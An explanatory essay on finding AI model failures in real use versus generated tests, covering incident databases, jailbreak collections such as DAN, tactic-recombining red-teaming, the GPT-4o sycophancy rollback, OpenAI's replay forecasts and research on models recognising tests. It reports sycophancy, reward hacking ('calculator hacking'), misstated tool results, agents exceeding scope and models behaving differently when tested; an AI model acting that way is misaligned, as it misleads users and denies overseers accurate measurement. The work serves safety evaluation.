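Once a model is in use, its developer no longer has to invent prompts, because users send more of them than any test set contains. But it is hard to find out which replies were failures. For example, a chatbot might tell somebody that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. Before the developer can use that mistake to improve a later model, somebody has to notice, record and reproduce it, connect it with similar cases, fix the cause and add a test for it, and some failures are lost at each step.

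### From a bad reply to a new test

The person who asked about the medicines probably didn't know the answer, so they would have trouble spotting the error. Insults are much easier to notice. The invented figures below show how this difference can mislead a developer about its model.

| Failure | Times per week | Users who notice | Share of those who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a nonexistent source | 10,000 | 5% | 2% | 10 |
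| Insults the user | 500 | 100% | 20% | 100 |

Judging by the reports, insults are ten times as common as invented sources. In fact they are 20 times rarer.

Developers have other ways to notice failures, but each has gaps. A classifier can scan all the traffic, but it finds only the kinds of failure it was trained to recognise. Journalists prefer dramatic cases. Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, which directs skilled people towards whatever the rules reward. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, it did not pay for jailbreaks or for getting a model to say offensive things. Even serious failures can take a long time to come to light. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later.

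A failure that somebody notices may still leave no useful record. A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy but not why. Some people complain only to a friend, or delete the chat. When people run a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer never receives the conversation.

To reproduce the failure, an engineer needs the same version of the model, the whole conversation, the operator's hidden instructions, and any stored memories or web pages the model was given. Even with all of these, a prompt that causes the failure 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of not causing it in ten tries, so the engineer may close the report as a fluke.

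Grouping cases by subject can hide a shared cause. The mistake about medicines and bad advice about a business plan, for example, may both come from the model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. If an engineer files one under health and the other under finance, neither group may look large enough to investigate.

Developers can make some repairs quickly, such as changing the model's instructions, blocking a phrase or going back to the previous version. But blocking a phrase stops only the reported wording, and a later model may fail in the same way unless the developer keeps a test for the failure. If that test is a real conversation, removing the user's personal details may also remove whatever set off the failure. A saved test also becomes less informative once developers have trained a model on it, as Samvelyan and colleagues found with Llama 2.

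### Incident databases

People outside the companies collect failures too, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors turn them into numbered incidents. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, ending at number 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). By September, its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used licence-plate readers to track a woman.

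As that case suggests, much of the database has little to do with language model failures. Of the 148 new incidents, 27 were scams and impersonations, in which the software often did what its user wanted. Another 18 involved robotaxis and other machines. A chatbot developer would learn more from the 11 cases about self-harm, violence and dangerous advice, or from the 19 about false citations and similar errors in formal records. Even these usually reach the database as news stories, which seldom include the full conversation an engineer would need.

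Incidents can also enter the database late. One of the new entries concerns Character.AI chatbots that reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content. The incident is dated June 2024, about two years before the database added it.

Atherton warns against using these entries to measure how often harms occur. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. He had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, many from similar searches of non-English media. The rise from 109 to 148 therefore partly reflects what he chose to look for.

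Booth (2026) reports that the database recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The increase could reflect wider use of AI or greater interest from journalists. Since nobody counts the uses that went well, the database cannot show how often AI use leads to an incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects cases automatically from news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD has not necessarily found ten times as many failures, because a hazard need not have harmed anyone. One entry that month was about a warning from China's spy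 chief.

Neither collection shows how many failures testers catch before release. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the cases in the AI Incident Database as occurring before deployment. It uses a language model to assign these labels from the submitted reports, so individual labels may be wrong. The share would probably be low however good the testing was, because failures that developers catch in private rarely make the news.

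### Chat logs and shared jailbreaks

Chat logs include the ordinary conversations that incident databases leave out. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who let them publish their conversations. They collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and a 2025 version has about 4.8 million. Anyone can search these logs for failures that no user reported.

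At least one of two automatic classifiers marked about 10% of the users' messages and 7% of the chatbot's replies as toxic. These figures are a poor guide to ChatGPT as a whole. People reached the free service through Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, and did not need an account, which may have attracted those who wanted to write things they would not put under their own name. (The next section covers replaying WildChat conversations through newer models.)

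People also share the prompts that work. In the best-known early jailbreak, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "do anything now", who ignored all rules. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2023, revised in 2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets from the last weeks of 2022 through 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

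They then combined jailbreaks with 390 forbidden questions and tried them on six models. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days, where OpenAI could have found it with a web search. Developers evidently do not always fix publicly known failures, although they may leave an old jailbreak alone because blocking it would make the model refuse harmless role play.

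A collection like this is strong on deliberate attacks, since people boast about those. It would contain nothing about the medicines.

### Studying traffic without reading it

A developer has a much larger log than WildChat in its own traffic, but users do not expect its staff to read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic built *Clio* (2024) to find patterns in conversations while showing analysts only summaries of groups. It works in four steps:

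1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify the user.
2. A program turns the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. A language model names and describes each group. The program drops groups with too few users or conversations.
4. A language model arranges the groups into broader themes and checks the descriptions for private details that slipped through.

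The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 made-up conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real traffic, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam. A reviewer who saw only one of those conversations might have noticed nothing suspicious. Clio also found false alarms by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged, for example, people who wanted help with their own CVs.

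The protection for users makes rare failures harder to find. If only six people received the bad advice about medicines and the minimum group size is larger than six, Clio would either drop their conversations or put them in a large group about health, whose description would be unlikely to mention them. The failure may also be missing from the summaries Clio writes before grouping, since "The user asked whether two medicines are safe together" is a good summary whether or not the answer was correct.

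Clio works better when analysts know what they are looking for and have enough cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used similar methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users rated conversations with more potential to distort more favourably than others, so a developer that waited for complaints would have missed many of them.

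### New test prompts from old tricks

Researchers can also use the tricks in chat logs to generate tests. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched WildChat and another public collection of a million conversations for users' attempts to get harmful replies. They used a language model to describe the tactics in each attempt, such as setting the request in a novel or telling the chatbot how to begin its answer. They then merged the descriptions, about 105,000 in total, into 5,700 distinct tactics.

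Each test prompt starts as a plain harmful request, which a red-team model rewrites to combine several tactics drawn at random. Filters then discard prompts that have drifted from the original request or lost their harmful intent.

Recombining tactics can produce attacks that no user has tried. One user may have presented a request as part of a novel and another may have dictated the first words of the model's reply, while nobody had used both to ask about forging a passport. The 5,700 tactics can form about 16 million pairs. Jiang and colleagues report up to 4.6 times as many different successful attacks as earlier methods found.

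They also used the method to build a training set of 262,000 examples. Some are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, included so that a model does not learn to refuse every request framed as part of a novel. Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with multiple-choice questions.

WildTeaming takes attack tactics from users' chat logs and has a language model use them to write many test prompts. Because a program draws the tactics at random, the failure rate does not measure how often failures occur in real use. The prompts also miss tactics that nobody had yet tried on the chatbots in those logs. Since the search starts from attacks, it provides little evidence about failures on innocent requests.

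### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned of one such failure after it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, behavior known as sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

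Before launching the update, OpenAI ran standard sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert staff also chatted with the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, it gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

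None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and the positive response from users, and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

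The users' response was weaker evidence than it looked. The update's training had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to please users tends to get good ratings from them. Testers have the same problem when they score a search with the judge that guided it.

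OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This case only partly fits the description it is often given, that real use exposed a failure testers could not have imagined. OpenAI's staff had already thought of sycophancy, and a red-team model could easily have written prompts to test for it, such as one from a user who plans to give up prescribed medicine and wants praise. The release process lacked a judge that would have counted giving that praise as a failure. Users in the small trial did not identify the failure either, at least not through the measures OpenAI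 was watching. Users did so only once the update had reached everyone and enough people complained in words.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also planned to let volunteers test some models and comment on them before general release.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

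In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour. The model was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back, according to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

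Complaints are a poor way to find these faults, because a user who believes a false account of the model's work has no reason to report it. Flattery is at least visible to the person being flattered. An agent that exceeds its instructions can also do damage that going back to an older version of the model will not undo. These faults were therefore worth testing for before release.

The decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence that the tests were accurate. OpenAI's public statements gave no failure rates, and because the model was never released, nobody can compare the test results with what users would have experienced. Shelving it also meant that users went without its improvements. The contrast with GPT-4o doesn't prove that testing had improved in general, only that OpenAI lacked the relevant test for GPT-4o and later found a problem in the shelved model and acted on it. Its tests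 may still miss failures in released models.

### How the two approaches compare

The strongest argument for generated tests is that they can find failures before users do. Microsoft took 16 hours to withdraw Tay, and OpenAI took about five days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to the end of the rollback. Both companies responded quickly, but people had already encountered the failures. This matters most when a single failure is serious and testers can describe it in advance, as with prompt injections that steal private files, because waiting until someone is harmed would be hard to defend.

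Waiting for users to find a failure may be reasonable if the failure is mild and reversible. If a chatbot overuses a phrase, users will soon notice and be only mildly irritated. A developer that tried to test for every such failure would delay its releases and still miss some.

Building a system to generate test prompts can be expensive, as with GPT-Red, while the prompts that users write cost the developer nothing. Once a team has built a red-team model and a judge, though, testing another thousand prompts takes only computing power, whereas investigating a thousand complaints takes people. Users also bear most of the harm from failures after release, so collecting failures this way looks cheaper in a company's accounts than it is.

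Generated testing has the advantage of letting the tester control the inputs. A tester can change one detail and keep everything else the same, as Anthropic did with Petri. Users' conversations differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which detail caused a failure. The tester can also run the same prompts on every new version of a model. Complaint counts can change even when the model has not. If a newspaper prints an amusing failure, thousands of people may try to repeat it, and the number of reports will rise sharply.

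Generated prompts also protect privacy better, since they need not contain anyone's private information. Developers who collect real conversations have to choose how much detail to give up, because full transcripts are the most useful for reproducing a failure but also expose the most about the user.

Prompts from real use are more realistic than generated ones. People bring half-finished thoughts, wrong assumptions, long documents and tasks that no tester would invent, and they send each kind of request as often as they need it. Developers need this distribution of prompts to estimate how common a failure is. Real conversations also contain fewer cues that a model could recognize as signs of a test.

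The main reason to expect real use to reveal surprising failures is its volume. If a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, and each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users receives just one reply, about 50 people would encounter it in a week. A test of 100,000 prompts drawn from the same distribution would have only a 1% chance of producing it even once. A red-team model can improve on that chance if it targets the kind of prompt that causes the failure. When nobody knows which prompts to target, real use is more likely to reveal the failure, provided that at least one of the 50 users notices and reports it.

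A developer can also use what it learns from one approach in the other. It can generate a thousand variations of the prompt behind an odd complaint to see how far the failure extends. After release, it can use a traffic classifier to look for failures that testers found earlier.

### European law requires both

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The developers must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The "systemic risk" category covers the most capable models, and the law presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

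The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Linford (2026) reports in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* that the AI Office sent its first requests under the Act to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, over incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits.

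A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. OpenAI has also begun to publish some cases. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) covers six that the company disclosed in September 2026.

The law requires developers to report only serious incidents, such as those involving a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. The wrong answer about medicines would count if it put somebody in hospital and the developer found out. If the user asked a pharmacist first and avoided harm, the developer would not have to report the answer, even though the model had failed in the same way.

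## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer that has collected conversations with one model can use them to test the next. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this, which it calls deployment simulation. The prompts are a random sample of what users send, so the new model's failure rate on them is a direct estimate of how often it would fail in real use, and no user sees its replies.

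### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, divide it into five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The new model replies to each message.
3. An automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
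4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for every kind of misbehaviour they want to track. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model to plan a weekend in Lisbon, got an itinerary and then asked about train times. If the program picks the user's second message, the new model receives the first request, the old model's itinerary and the question about trains, and answers that question. The replay stops there because nobody knows what the user would have written back. Simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

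The check after release can show that a forecast was wrong, but it doesn't test the judge. If the judge misses half of all invented facts, the forecast and the later measurement will both be half the true rate, so they will still agree.

### Representative prompts against hard ones

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they reply. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a program removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and coding sessions in Codex, so the results cover only part of what people do with the models.

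The judge, GPT-5, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, extremist propaganda, or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For those nine, the judge also read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI does not publish.

OpenAI usually tests for prohibited content with a set called Challenging Prompts. These are also real messages, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the 20 categories. There were 13 cases in those nine categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did in seven (54%).

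Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they produced no failures in any of the four models and so could not show a change. Without extremism, the replay scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven, a much smaller lead. On the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

The researchers also used the hard-prompt results to forecast real failure rates, by fitting a line for each category between the logarithm of the test result and the logarithm of the real rate in the three earlier models. These forecasts can be far off when a model does well on the test. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, so the forecast was only 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the replay's forecast was 12.0. The replay's forecasts were closer than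 the hard-prompt forecasts in six of the nine categories. Their average advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Prompts that broke earlier models also reveal little about situations in which only the new model fails. OpenAI still uses them for stress-testing, and its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model) gives results for both hard and representative prompts. The hard prompts themselves needed checking, since OpenAI found that a low score on hate came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

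### No better overall than the old model's rates

A developer could also skip the replay and assume that the new model will fail just as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than this assumption across the 20 categories, but the forecasts were not.

The table shows three forecasts that came closer than the old rates and three that did worse. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

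| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating things its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
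| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast rate q against the K failures that the judge found in N real replies:

−[K · ln q + (N − K) · ln(1 − q)] / N

The score is lower when the forecast gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The replay scored better in 11 categories and worse in nine, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the predicted advantage). Common failures count most in this average. The replay did much better on tool results and much worse on untrue statements, and these differences almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

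The replay's error was smaller than the old rate's in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This split favors the replay, because choosing categories that changed at least 1.5-fold guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least that much. It also requires knowing the new rates, which nobody does before release.

Forecast and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across three releases and 20 categories. Much of that correlation probably reflects how widely the categories differ, from about one failure per 100,000 replies to several hundred, since common failures tend to stay common. OpenAI also reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. That may be accurate enough to decide which problems to work on first, but it is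 too coarse to detect a 20% increase.

OpenAI's June announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the team filed them publicly in advance. According to the more exact account in the July version of the paper, the team filed forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the replay and filed new ones on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the replay had seemed slightly better on average than the old rates.

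### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI first saw it in GPT-5.1 and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A tester would be unlikely to think of writing prompts for this in advance.

Williams and colleagues replayed users' GPT-5 conversations on GPT-5.1 and found that their automatic audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. This is the best evidence that a replay can find failures nobody has thought of, but the researchers call it limited. They already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and the behaviour was common in GPT-5.1.

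The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that there were at most ten such kinds and that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

The replay suggested that calculator hacking would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4. Instead, it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer relying on the forecast would have stopped worrying about the behaviour.

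### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users send the new model different things. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / real rate)

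The forecast and the self-replay use the same model and the same replay software, so any difference between them comes from the change in conversations. The self-replay and real use share the model and the conversations, so any difference between them comes from the replay environment. These two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be correct by chance, as when the change in conversations doubles it and a flaw in the replay halves it.

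The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses. They say they have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

Changes in use mattered less, but these four models were similar and people used them in similar ways. A new tool could quickly change what people ask for. Using the newest conversations may help, because failure rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so not all of that variation came from users.

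### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents' environments are the hardest to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files and services have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it could leak or delete data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulator four aids:

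- the record of the original session, so that it can return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

A separate model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

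A more capable model might still detect the difference. The original record is also less useful when the new model does something its predecessor did not, which is often how a new kind of misbehaviour begins.

### A version for outsiders

University researchers and government institutes can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%.

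Outsiders also cannot read the models' private reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on the nine conduct categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis that included more models, found that the loss from hiding the reasoning was greatest for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, since a judge can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

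WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misstating tool results, than for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which would be difficult with private data. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, since WildChat's prompts here are everyday chats from 2023 and Petri's scenarios are staged temptations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a general tendency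 to behave safely, or that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, and although another judge produced nearly the same ranking, it was also an OpenAI model.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Unlike most generated tests, a replay also looks like real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, developers will underestimate how often it misbehaves with users.

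Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of those from replayed traffic. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

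The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% and 76% of the same two groups of tests. On all three measures, the replay's figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

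The labels show that a transcript contains clues that a model can find when asked to look. They don't show that the target detected those clues while replying, or that it would have replied differently without them. For example, a model can identify a mathematics problem as part of a test and still solve it as it would for a student.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Editing a model's reasoning can show whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments on OpenAI's o3 in which removing remarks about being in a test made bad behaviour more common and adding them made it less common. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers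 of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found a pattern of internal activity in reasoning models associated with recognising a test, and made it stronger or weaker. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. A model that recognises a test may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake, so test awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

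Such experiments are hard to interpret because the change may affect behaviour in some other way. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity changed when the model wrote sentences such as "This appears to be a test." Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such sentences. As they held more neurons, the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

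To check whether QwQ-32B had been refusing because it thought it was in a test, Feng and colleagues took questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the change. Holding 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. The loss of sentences mentioning a test explained only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. Unspoken awareness could account for at most 39% to 47%. If refusals fall when an experiment suppresses awareness, the experiment may have damaged the model's ability to refuse.

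Counting how often models mention being tested has also become less informative. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought that awareness was declining.

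*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. The models' internal activity separated test questions from WildChat messages better than chance in all six, but it barely predicted which replies would mention a test. Some of that separation may reflect other differences between the two, such as subject or style.

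A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. The experiment shows that unspoken awareness of being tested can affect behaviour, but because the models were trained to behave differently in tests, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

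Donnelly and colleagues looked for a way to detect silent awareness. They trained a model to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then used the symbol as the correct answer for each prompt when checking three families of methods that read a model's internal activity. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the symbol would appear.

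A replay avoids much of this difficulty. If a model is about as suspicious in replayed conversations as in real ones, this should affect both failure rates about equally, and the forecast can still be right. But ordinary chats seldom give a model the chance to sabotage a project or escape oversight, so testers have to invent those situations, and models are good at recognising them as tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, it concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because the model recognised the tests so often.

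OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could also be a problem for replays, because nine of the replay's 20 categories rely on a judge that reads the model's reasoning. If that reasoning leaves out what the model is doing, the judge will miss failures both before and after release.

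## What a clean test says about rare failures

Suppose a developer replays a million real conversations through a new model and finds no failures of a particular kind. Even if the model cannot tell it is being tested and the judge makes no mistakes, the model may fail this way after release, because the failure may be too rare to appear in a million conversations.

### The rule of three

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n replies can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read that an operation has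 had no complications.

For the million conversations, the bound is 3 per million. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples this size would contain no failures.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is well below the bound. It has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet it will occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. The developer would need a sample of about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

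If the judge catches only a share c of the failures, the bound weakens from 3/n to 3/(cn), so missing half of them doubles it. The bound also requires the replies to be independent. Suppose the million replies come from only 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 replies to each, and that one prompt in 10,000 causes the failure. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts causes it, in which case the extra replies to each prompt can't reveal it.

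### Why the rule does not cover a red-team model's prompts

The bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. If a red-team model writes 10,000 independent prompts and none fails, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of its prompts would fail. Users write different prompts, and the failure rate on those could be higher.

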